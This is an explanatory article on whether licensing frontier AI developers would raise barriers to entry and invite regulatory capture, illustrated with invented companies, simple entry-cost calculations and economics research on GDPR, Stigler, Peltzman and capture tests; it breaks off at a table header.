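# AI licensing, barriers to entry and regulatory capture

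## What is the objection to licensing AI developers?

The main economic objection to licensing AI developers is that it would protect the large companies that already build the most capable models. Under a licensing system, nobody could train or release such models without permission from a public authority. Large companies can afford to meet a license's terms and are well placed to help write them, which is not true of most startups, university groups and open-source projects. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework later that year. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces the support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to deal with afterwards.

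How much force this has depends on what "license" means, and people use the word loosely.

### Licenses and their alternatives

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, defines licensing as authorization to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. Each applicant needs its own license. An official reviews the application, often at length, and can refuse it.

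Larkspur, an imaginary company with forty employees, has a new model that it wants to sell. Under a licensing law, it must apply, submit its evidence and wait for approval. If it starts selling before approval, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Under registration, Larkspur files a form describing the model, perhaps pays a fee, and goes ahead. The authority knows that the model exists but has no power to stop it. It can penalize Larkspur for not filing the form, but not for the model's qualities. A statute's label is a poor guide to which system it creates. Guha and colleagues point out that US pesticide "registration" involves a detailed review of a product's costs and benefits before approval, which effectively makes it a license.

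Under a disclosure duty, Larkspur must publish facts about its model, such as test results or a safety plan, so that customers, researchers and journalists can judge it for themselves. Under voluntary certification, an outside body checks the model against a standard and lets Larkspur display a mark if it passes. Larkspur can decline the check and still sell lawfully, though it may lose customers who care about the mark.

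Liability requires nothing in advance, so it is the cheapest arrangement for a small company on the day it launches. If the model injures someone, the victim sues and a court decides whether Larkspur pays. But liability is weakest against catastrophes, which are what people fear most from AI. A forty-person company can't pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of a judgment larger than everything it owns does little to make it more careful.

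Legislators can combine these tools. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have required registration, testing, incident reports and audits as conditions of a license. Legislators can also attach the license to different stages of the work. Smith separates the data center that houses the chips, the training of the model, and its deployment to users. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that OpenAI researchers worked on, discusses licenses for deployment and for development. One reason it gives for licensing development is that a model can be stolen or leaked before its release. The stage matters a lot to Larkspur because a refusal before training would only lose it the work it put into its application, while a refusal at deployment would also lose it the whole training budget.

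### Who has to prove what

Licensing moves the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence, from the government to the developer. If the law instead forbade companies to release a model that gives working instructions for making nerve agents, the government would have to discover a violation and prove it, and a developer whose model gave no such instructions would have little to file. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), which opposes licensing, quotes a definition under which products and activities are unlawful until the applicant has proven otherwise.

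That makes a license cost more than a ban on stated conduct, because every applicant has to pay for the evidence, including the harmless ones. Delays at an overworked licensing office would also leave Larkspur paying salaries with nothing to sell, whereas it could keep trading if the agency enforcing a ban were overworked.

It is also unclear what would count as proof that a model is safe. A developer can test whether a model gives instructions for making nerve agents, but showing that it is safe in general is much more open-ended. Guha and colleagues observe that approval standards work best when the tests resemble the product's real use, as crash tests resemble crashes, and a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so the licensing authority must decide which updates require a new application.

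These effects are not inevitable. A license with a short, fixed list of tests might well cost Larkspur less than a vague ban with ruinous penalties, because its lawyers would have to guess what the ban covers.

There is still a respectable case for putting the burden on developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers a rule that would require them to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers know more about their systems than any official does, and know it earlier. The paper adds that the rule would cover only a handful of companies, which have the resources to comply. But the point about resources applies to companies already at the frontier, not to Larkspur, which is trying to join them.

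### Which models a license would cover

Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. That threshold changes whenever someone releases a better model, which makes it awkward to write into a statute. Developers also can't be sure before training whether a model will meet it.

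Legislators therefore tend to use proxies, such as a company's revenue, its spending or a compute threshold. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two examples, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a 2023 US executive order. Compute is an imperfect proxy because better algorithms let smaller models match the abilities of larger ones.

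An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of data, to change its behavior or add a skill. As Guha and colleagues note, fine-tuning can raise a model's capabilities after release, so an authority may approve a model whose later version it would have refused. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

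### The law in December 2026

No developer currently needs a license to train or release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for voluntary government access to some models before release and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would go further, but it is not law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.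 Illinois also requires a yearly audit (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). New York's statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that pose systemic risk, but does not require developers to get a license.

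### Two claims in one objection

Critics of licensing usually make two claims together, and it helps to pull them apart.

The cost claim is that a license keeps small developers out even if the regulator is honest and competent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an application costs $10 million in testing, paperwork and staff. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half of the $20 million that Larkspur has raised. Guha and colleagues warn that a sufficiently onerous license would work as a partial ban. Experience with the regulator also helps, even without lobbying. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on how approval of frontier AI might work, notes that firms that bring many products to a regulator are likely to face shorter waits and lighter demands for evidence.

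One objection is that large developers will shape the rules in their own favor, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often play a decisive part in drafting it, and so "convert public fears into private moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep rivals out.

The cost claim could be true even if the influence claim is false. If an agency were free of industry influence and required exactly the tests needed for safety, those tests could still cost more than Larkspur can afford.

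Large developers' influence over the licensing agency can also exclude competitors even when applying costs nothing. Suppose the application is free and the agency pays for all the testing, but large developers persuade it to require every license holder to monitor what its users do with the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can comply at modest expense, but a developer of open-weight models can't comply however much it spends, because it never sees what people do with their copies.

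The usual version of the influence claim leaves out that companies can also lobby for weak rules. If the large developers persuade the agency to accept thin evidence, Larkspur gets a license as easily as they do. The public then bears the risk, but competition is unharmed. Incumbents' influence over the rules therefore isn't enough to show that entrants will be shut out. Incumbents must also have more to gain from excluding rivals than from going easy on themselves, and this may differ from one rule to the next.

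The two claims also call for different remedies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for AI risks, lists the burden on small and open-source developers separately from capture by incumbents. It proposes to ease the burden with lighter duties for lesser systems and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). Its safeguards against capture are cooling-off periods, panels drawn from several interests, and technical staff within the governing body. *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for small firms, funded by application fees. Such a subsidy might cover the cost of Larkspur's application, but it would not change who drafted the application form.

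Even if both claims are true, licensing is not necessarily a mistake. Any effective license excludes somebody, and surgeons are licensed precisely to keep untrained people out of operating theaters. The loss of competition has to be weighed against the harm that the license prevents. If frontier models carry a real chance of disaster and a license would reduce it appreciably, higher prices and fewer companies could be worth accepting. *Frontier AI Regulation* limits the case for licensing to the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 it said that licensing the systems of the time might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

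The safety benefit of licensing needs evidence just as its costs do, and Guha and colleagues doubt the benefit would be large. A license tied to compute would miss small but capable models, and they think the danger of biological weapons may lie more in laboratories with poor oversight than in chatbots. They add that openness helps outsiders find flaws, so a license that drives out open models could somewhat reduce both safety and competition. To support their view on biological weapons, they showed that Wikipedia offered pointers on pandemic pathogens much like those an earlier study had drawn from chatbots, but a comparison with the chatbots of 2023 is very weak evidence about the models of 2026. Their point about small models has held up better because it depends on how a compute threshold works, not on how capable AI was in a particular year.

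The case for licensing also depends on the alternative, which is realistically some mixture of registration, disclosure and liability rather than no rules at all. If that mixture would prevent most of the same harm, it is hard to justify shutting out even a few companies like Larkspur. But liability is much less effective when the harm is more than any company could pay for, which makes the case for requiring permission first considerably stronger.

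## How can a license raise costs more for small developers than for large ones?

A license is a greater burden for a small developer mainly because much of the cost of getting one, which economists call a fixed compliance cost, is the same regardless of the developer's size. The wait for a decision and the risk of refusal add to the burden, and all three make investors less willing to fund an attempt to get a license.

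### The decision to enter

Before building a model, a company compares what it expects to earn with what it has to spend. Under a licensing law, it should go ahead if

*p* × *V* ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> > *E* + *C*

*V* is the profit the company would make by selling the model immediately, before subtracting the costs on the right. *T* is the wait in years, *p* is the probability of approval, and *r* is the yearly return that investors demand. *E* is the cost of entry, mostly the cost of building the model, and *C* is the cost of compliance. The company spends *E* and *C* even if the authority denies the license.

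Suppose Larkspur has raised $20 million and would need all of it to build a model that would bring in $40 million. Without a licensing law, Larkspur builds the model and expects a $20 million profit.

A license that costs $10 million to apply for would raise Larkspur's costs to $30 million. That is still less than $40 million, so the project is worthwhile if somebody will lend or invest the extra money. If the license also takes a year to get, the $40 million arrives a year late. Investors in a company as risky as Larkspur might want a return of 25% a year, and at that rate the delayed $40 million is worth $32 million today, which makes the project barely worth doing. If the authority also refuses one application in five, the expected value falls to $25.6 million, which is less than the $30 million cost, and Larkspur gives up. The project would still have been worthwhile with any two of these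 burdens.

Brightwater, an imaginary large company, plans a model on ten times the scale, which would cost $200 million to build and bring in $400 million. Its application also costs $10 million. Even if Brightwater faced the same wait, chance of approval and investor demands as Larkspur, its expected revenue, discounted for the wait, would be $256 million. That exceeds its costs of $210 million, so it would go ahead. It would probably also have a better chance of approval and investors who accept a lower return. With a 95% chance of approval and investors who want 10% a year, its discounted expected revenue would be about $345 million.

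The fixed cost stops Larkspur from going ahead. If the application fee and testing costs shrank in proportion to the project, Larkspur would pay $1 million and proceed despite the wait and the risk of refusal.

Being established also helps, even for a company no bigger than Larkspur. If Larkspur's model had been on sale before the law took effect, the company would already have spent the $20 million. It would only have to weigh the $10 million application against the $25.6 million, and applying would clearly be worthwhile.

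If the authority ruled before training, Larkspur would spend the $20 million only after an approval. Its expected gain would then be $12.8 million, more than the $10 million application cost, so it would apply. The drawback is that the authority would have no finished model to test.

These numbers leave out the salaries Larkspur would pay during the wait, while Brightwater's staff could work on products that already earn money. Medical devices offer some evidence on the effects of delay. The economist Ariel Stern estimated that the extra wait for the first device of a new kind uses up 16 to 21 percent of the time its maker could expect to have the market to itself, as Smith School of Business reports in *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Companies short of money made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of the companies that went first than of those that followed.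 This is consistent with delay hurting such companies most, although they might avoid untried products anyway.

A refusal is also harder on a company with one product. If Brightwater makes ten applications with an 80% chance each, it can expect about eight approvals and absorb the refusals. Larkspur has only one application, and a refusal would probably force it to close. It also may not know *C* in advance, because an authority that decides case by case can ask for more tests halfway through.

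### How investors react

Larkspur's investors face the same calculation, and can put their money elsewhere. Fixed costs add risk because a company has to pay them even when its sales are poor. *Price of regulations* (2024) found that US stock market investors earn higher returns on companies with large fixed regulatory costs, which suggests that they want compensation for that risk. If the same holds for startups, a license raises *r* as well as *C*.

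The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, provides more direct evidence on startups. It took effect in May 2018 and brings fixed costs and legal uncertainty, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. We can therefore learn something from it about those two burdens, but little about waiting for approval or being refused, because the GDPR, unlike a license, doesn't require companies to get permission before they handle personal data.

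*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. First funding rounds fell by 17.8 percent. Deals by investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for deals by investors from the startup's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors had a better idea of what compliance would cost and how strictly their regulators would enforce the law.

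The 26.1 percent figure may be too high. If some American investors moved money from European startups to American ones, the gap between the two would grow by more than Europe lost. But a comparison with countries outside both regions showed a similarly large fall, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to this shift. The drop was steepest in the first six months, and the data end a year and a half after the law took effect. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that investors moved toward startups closer to home. They also shared more deals, often with a European investor in the lead, which made up for part of the decline.

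### What happened to apps and websites

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

The number of new apps that later reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently couldn't predict very well which apps would succeed. If AI developers are no better at this, a compliance cost that discourages unpromising projects will also discourage some that would have done very well.

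The finding about disappearing apps is shaky. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns pointed out that Google began removing outdated apps from its store in 2018. Apple's store had no comparable drop, though the same law applied. The evidence for a fall in new apps is more convincing, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps roughly halved on Apple's store as well. Still, they had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, and a maturing market could have slowed new releases on both stores.

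Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, a sample that excluded those who had gone out of business. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

None of this evidence compares small developers with large ones, but *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) comes closer. It examines the outside vendors that websites use for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors, which often involve handling personal data. The study recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, connecting to the sites as if from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors and had mostly kept the large ones. The usual index of market concentration, which is the sum of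 the squares of the companies' market shares, rose by 17 percent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to roughly their starting levels, although the advertising market was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites' use of vendors had been growing before the law, and regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. The initial rise in concentration was also from a low base, from 146 to 171 on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000.

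The small vendors in this study were hurt by losing customers, but the study does not show that they paid more to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have thought the large vendors were legally safer or had better products. A company like Larkspur could meet every requirement and still lose customers who weren't sure that it had.

### The burden on mid-sized companies

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) looks beyond privacy law to regulation more broadly. It uses government survey data on about 1.2 million US workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each company's wage bill that went to tasks such as inspections, record-keeping and compliance reports. The share peaked in companies with about 500 employees, where it was about 47 percent higher than in the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than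 in the largest. If fixed costs were all that mattered, it should have been highest in the smallest companies.

Fixed costs seem to explain why the share falls above 500 employees. Larger companies give more of their compliance work to specialists, who presumably do it more efficiently. Trebbi and colleagues found that the burden is lighter below 500 employees mainly because many rules exempt small companies or require less of them. They found no sign that inspectors were more lenient with small companies.

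So size doesn't automatically make regulation cheaper, and legislators can protect small companies. But Larkspur would benefit only if the licensing law had an exemption that covered it. A license for every model above a compute threshold would give no discount to a forty-person company that trained one. The survey also covers only existing companies, so it misses any that decided not to start. Nor does it separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which matters most to a company making that decision.

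### Why a company might want higher costs

Even after spending $10 million on an application, Brightwater might be better off with the licensing law than without it if the law does more damage to its competitors.

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) sets out the classic version of this argument. Its model has one dominant company and many small ones that have to accept the going price. When a new rule raises the small companies' cost per sale, they sell less and the price goes up. The dominant company gets that higher price on everything it sells, so it gains as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

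If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the price rises by the increase in the small companies' cost per extra sale, multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

where *s* is the dominant company's share of the market. The other two letters describe what happens when the price rises by 1 percent: *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases, and *f* is the percentage by which the small companies increase their sales. Suppose that the dominant company has half the market, *d* is 1 and *f* is 2. The multiplier is then one half. If a rule adds $10 to the small companies' cost per sale, the price rises by about $5, and a dominant company whose own cost rises by only $2 makes an extra $3 on each sale.

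This doesn't always work. If customers can easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an older or foreign model, *d* is large and the price hardly changes. A company that already has nearly the whole market also gains little, because its rivals have few sales left to lose.

When raising rivals' costs works, it has an advantage over cutting prices to ruin a competitor. A price war loses the large company money at first and pays off only if the competitor leaves, whereas raising everyone's costs can be profitable immediately, even if all the competitors survive. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage agreement that, according to the economist Oliver Williamson, hurt small companies more than large ones because the small companies relied more on labor. They also note that a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the company that wants it.

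However, much of the cost of an AI license would be fixed, and a fixed cost doesn't make each sale more expensive. It affects prices only if it causes some companies to leave or stay out. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) find that a company can gain from higher fixed costs even if its own rise by more than its rival's.

Suppose two companies each earn $40 million before fixed costs of $30 million, leaving a profit of $10 million. Either would earn $90 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A new rule adds $11 million to each company's fixed costs, so if both stay, each loses $1 million. If one leaves, the other makes $49 million. Even if the rule had cost the survivor $44 million, four times what it cost the rival, the survivor would make $16 million, which is more than it made before the rule.

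A company that backs such a rule has to be confident that it will survive the higher costs. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rival can infer this confidence from its support for the rule, since no company would push for higher costs and then leave the market because of them. Large cash reserves would be stronger evidence. The gain also depends on how much competition remains. If Larkspur gives up but Brightwater still faces four other large developers, prices may barely change, and Brightwater will have gained very little for its $10 million.

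### When a license helps an unknown company

A license adds costs, but it can also bring in customers, and a little-known company may need that help more than a famous one does.

A hospital might pay $100,000 a year for a reliable model and nothing for an unreliable one. If it can't tell them apart and believes that a third of the models from unknown companies are unreliable, the most it will offer an unknown company is about $67,000. If a reliable model costs $80,000 a year to run and support, its developer would lose money at that price, while one that skimped on quality might still profit. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described how good products disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality and so pay too little for them.

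A license could fix this. If the authority keeps unreliable models off the market and the hospital trusts its judgment, the hospital will pay Larkspur the full $100,000. This raises *V* in the entry condition. Larkspur gave up when it expected $40 million, but it would go ahead if the license raised that to $47 million and the application cost, wait and risk of refusal stayed the same. Brightwater would gain less from approval if hospitals already trusted it. A license might also have helped the small vendors that websites dropped after the GDPR, because each website had to judge for itself which vendors were legally safe.

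*Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) showed that a minimum quality standard can make society better off in some markets of this kind, but doesn't always. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed this and concluded that buyers' ignorance alone is not enough to justify a license. Healthcare Economist notes that Leland thought voluntary certification would probably do better, since buyers who don't need reassurance could still buy from anyone.

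The benefit also depends on what the authority tests. If a hospital learns that Larkspur's model won't help anyone make a pathogen, it still doesn't know whether the model misreads patients' charts. A license that tested only for catastrophic risks would therefore raise *V* much less than one that tested for everyday reliability.

Medical devices face stricter testing requirements in the United States than in the EU. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the two and found patterns suggesting that buyers learn something valuable from the extra tests. The tests also delay new products and make them more expensive to launch. These costs may well matter more for small companies, since Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that easing US device rules increased innovation most among small and inexperienced companies.

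Leland also found that if an industry sets its own minimum standard, it will probably set it too high. A stricter standard keeps more competitors out, which raises the price that the remaining companies can charge. If established developers persuaded the authority to require another $10 million of testing, Larkspur would need to expect $62.5 million from its model, up from $47 million, for applying to be worthwhile.

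## How do regulated companies come to shape the rules that bind them?

Leland's warning about excessive standards applies to an industry that sets its own standards. But legislators and officials write licensing laws, so a company that wants strict terms for its rivals, or lenient ones for itself, has to persuade them. Economists and political scientists explain in several ways how companies do this, and not all of these explanations imply that new companies will suffer.

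### Why an industry would ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually seek regulation and benefit from it. He began with quotas on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, even though the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought the industry didn't ask for cash because a subsidy would attract new refiners, who would then claim a share. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

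Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because learning about each policy takes more effort than it is worth to them. Suppose a license lets five large AI developers raise their prices, which costs 100 million customers $1 each per year. No customer will spend an afternoon studying AI policy to save $1. But each developer would gain about $20 million a year and could spend some of it on lobbying and campaign contributions.

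Regulatory capture works less well when the losers are organized too. Stigler noticed that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers were farmers with good reason to resist higher fees. Large companies that buy AI services and investors in startups could resist in the same way. But people who would have founded a company in five years' time have nobody to lobby for them.

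Stigler tested his theory on two sets of state laws. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where the average rail journey was long, since trucks threatened the railroads less there. He also expected higher limits where the roads were better, because the public would worry less about damage. The data supported all three expectations, and each result was statistically significant.

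But a legislature that cared only about the public would also have considered the state of the roads. The results suggest that the railroads had some influence, but not that they controlled the outcome. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence of their influence. It limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to see how the number of stations could affect how much a truck damaged the road.

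The second test, on occupational licenses, gave much weaker results. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had many members and if they were concentrated in cities, where they could organize more easily. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, though all nine significant ones had the expected sign. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities clearly mattered but the number of members did not. An essay in ProMarket calls the analysis crude and notes that two brief case studies are a thin basis for a general theory of regulation.

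### Why an industry seldom gets everything it wants

Stigler accepted that politics limits what an industry can get. Small companies, for example, often have more influence over a political decision than their market share would give them. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and larger refiners received lower percentages. This fits Trebbi and colleagues' finding that many rules are less strict for small companies.

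Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned these limits into a model. Its regulator wants political support, which comes from customers when prices fall and from the industry when profits rise. The regulator should keep cutting the price until

*a* = *b* × *L*

where *a* is the support gained from customers by cutting the price another $1, *L* is the profit that the industry loses from that cut, and *b* is the support the regulator loses for each dollar of lost profit.

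Suppose customers would buy 50 million units at $50 and another million for every $1 off the price. If production costs nothing, $50 is the most profitable price and brings in $2.5 billion. Cutting it to $49 would cost the industry only $1 million, while customers would be about $50 million better off. A regulator who cares at all about customers' support will probably make that cut. Cutting the price from $10 to $9 would cost the industry $81 million and benefit customers by about $90 million, so a regulator might well stop before the price gets that low. The industry then earns more than it would under competition but less than if it set the price itself.

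Peltzman also found that regulators gain most from controlling prices and entry in industries that would otherwise be either very competitive or close to monopoly. They gain less where a few companies already keep the price between the competitive and monopoly levels. The market for frontier models seems to fit that description, although a politician who supports an AI license may be responding to public fear of the technology rather than to views about its price.

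It is unclear how well the theory applies to safety rules. In a retrospective essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman says capture fits trucking and occupational licensing but does not easily explain the growth of environmental and other social regulation around the time Stigler was writing. Conversable Economist adds that capture may become more likely over time when governments set prices and conditions of entry. An AI license would be meant to protect safety but would also control entry, as trucking licenses did, so neither group of cases is a perfect guide.

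### What the company knows and Congress doesn't

Companies can gain influence through information as well as through votes and money, as Laffont and Tirole (1988) show in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, a company knows how cheaply it can produce. An agency investigates and sometimes finds out, but Congress has to rely on the agency's report. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing.

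A company with low costs gains when the agency withholds evidence of them, because Congress will then pay the company as if its costs might be high. That gain can make it worthwhile for the company to reward the agency. Outright bribes are rare, but the company can offer officials jobs later, treat them as friends or refrain from criticizing the agency in public. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for producing evidence and by making the company's profits depend less on what the agency reports.

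In Laffont and Tirole's model, the only favor the agency can do for an interest group is to hide evidence from Congress. A group therefore has more power over the agency when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. If more production means more pollution, environmentalists as well as the company may prefer that Congress not learn how cheaply a factory could produce.

AI developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to make them supply the evidence, but it also gives them information they can hide. Suppose Brightwater's tests show that its model can help design a pathogen, and a friendly official leaves this out of a report. The rule would then be too weak. Or suppose Brightwater discovers that a $1 million test works as well as the $10 million test the authority requires. If the official doesn't report this, Larkspur keeps paying for the expensive one. Laffont and Tirole's model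 has a single company, or an industry acting as one, so we can't use it to judge which of these is more likely.

### Allies and shared assumptions

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls being surprised that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

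His explanation begins with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they close their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give a public reason for the law, so the bootleggers can benefit without having to give one. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves them few decisions to get wrong.

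Yandle later called this a crude theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it is easy to misuse. Researchers who fear a catastrophe and companies that fear competition could both support an AI license. But the companies' motives wouldn't make the researchers wrong, just as a bootlegger's profits don't show that Sunday drinking is harmless. The theory does give the researchers a reason to read the license's details carefully, since their allies may want a different version of it.

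Companies can influence regulators without paying them or striking even a tacit bargain. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which officials come to think like the industry they regulate and find it hard to imagine another approach. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on Kwak's work to identify three routes to cultural capture: group identity, relationships and status. An official may trust engineers because she used to be one, sees them socially or admires them, and she may be unaware of the influence.

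### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

People who complain of capture can mean opposite things. Carpenter and Moss distinguish entry-barrier capture, which protects established companies from new competitors, from corrosive capture, which makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires. Stigler focused mainly on barriers to entry, whereas most complaints in recent decades have been about weak rules and lax enforcement.

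These two aims should lead to different lobbying. If Brightwater wants to keep Larkspur out, it will ask for expensive tests that it already runs, and oppose exemptions and subsidies for small developers. Larkspur will take the opposite positions. If Brightwater mainly wants to save itself money, it will ask for cheap tests, long deadlines and a small enforcement budget, and Larkspur will probably agree. Both might also support a national law that overrides stricter state laws. Carpenter and Moss say that officials under President George W. Bush often used this method to deregulate.

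Carpenter and Moss think cultural capture is more likely to produce weak rules than barriers to entry, because a whole industry can unite behind lower costs, while barriers divide it. That seems right for an industry with thousands of companies, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, where a handful of large developers could agree on a barrier among themselves and ignore the rest of the industry.

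A single rule can also be both too weak and too strict. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them further spending while forcing competitors to meet the same standard. Such a rule wouldn't make Brightwater any safer, but could still cost Larkspur a lot. A company's position on exemptions, thresholds and the choice of tests is therefore a much better guide to which kind of capture to expect than its public support for licensing.

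### What a charge of capture has to show

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a regulation from its effects. But almost any regulation helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard by defining capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself."

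In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission got, he wrote, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested person predicted it.

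An imaginary AI rule can illustrate the three parts of their test. Suppose a licensing authority's draft rule requires 20 outside specialists to spend a month trying to get dangerous instructions out of each new model. The final rule requires 100, which raises the cost of an application from $2 million to $10 million. Larkspur gives up, and a newspaper reports that Brightwater lobbied for the change.

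A critic who calls this capture first has to say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could prove wrong. She might say that the extra 80 specialists are worth having only if they find serious dangers that the first 20 miss. She should settle this before looking at who gained, because otherwise she could treat Larkspur's departure as proof that the rule was bad.

She then has to show that the rule moved away from that standard. If the extra specialists found nothing serious in trials on ten earlier models, the rule probably did. If they got a recipe for a pathogen out of two of the models, her charge fails, however much Brightwater gained from the rule.

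Finally, she has to show that Brightwater acted, that it meant to move the rule away from the public interest, and that its efforts caused an appreciable part of the change. A letter to the authority would show action, and an internal memo about keeping small rivals out would be good evidence of intent, but neither would prove that the lobbying made a difference. It quite possibly made none if the authority's own scientists had recommended 100 specialists before Brightwater wrote. She would need the same evidence if Brightwater had instead talked the authority down from 100 specialists to 20.

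Even if she proves all this, she hasn't shown that the license should be abolished. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing it. If the license prevents $500 million of expected harm a year and the unnecessary testing and lost competition cost $50 million, the obvious remedy is to reduce the number of specialists.

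Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the US airline industry, comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove what part the airlines' actions played. They admit that requiring evidence of intent may make them miss real cases, though they think false accusations are the more common error.

That is a sensible standard for accusing a company of something it has done. But a legislature deciding whether to create a license has no captured rule to examine yet, and it can't wait for a memo to leak. It has to estimate the risk of capture from the companies' incentives and from what happened in comparable industries.

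### What people in AI policy have seen

Wei and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy in the United States. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. A few interviewees were in Europe, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

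| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
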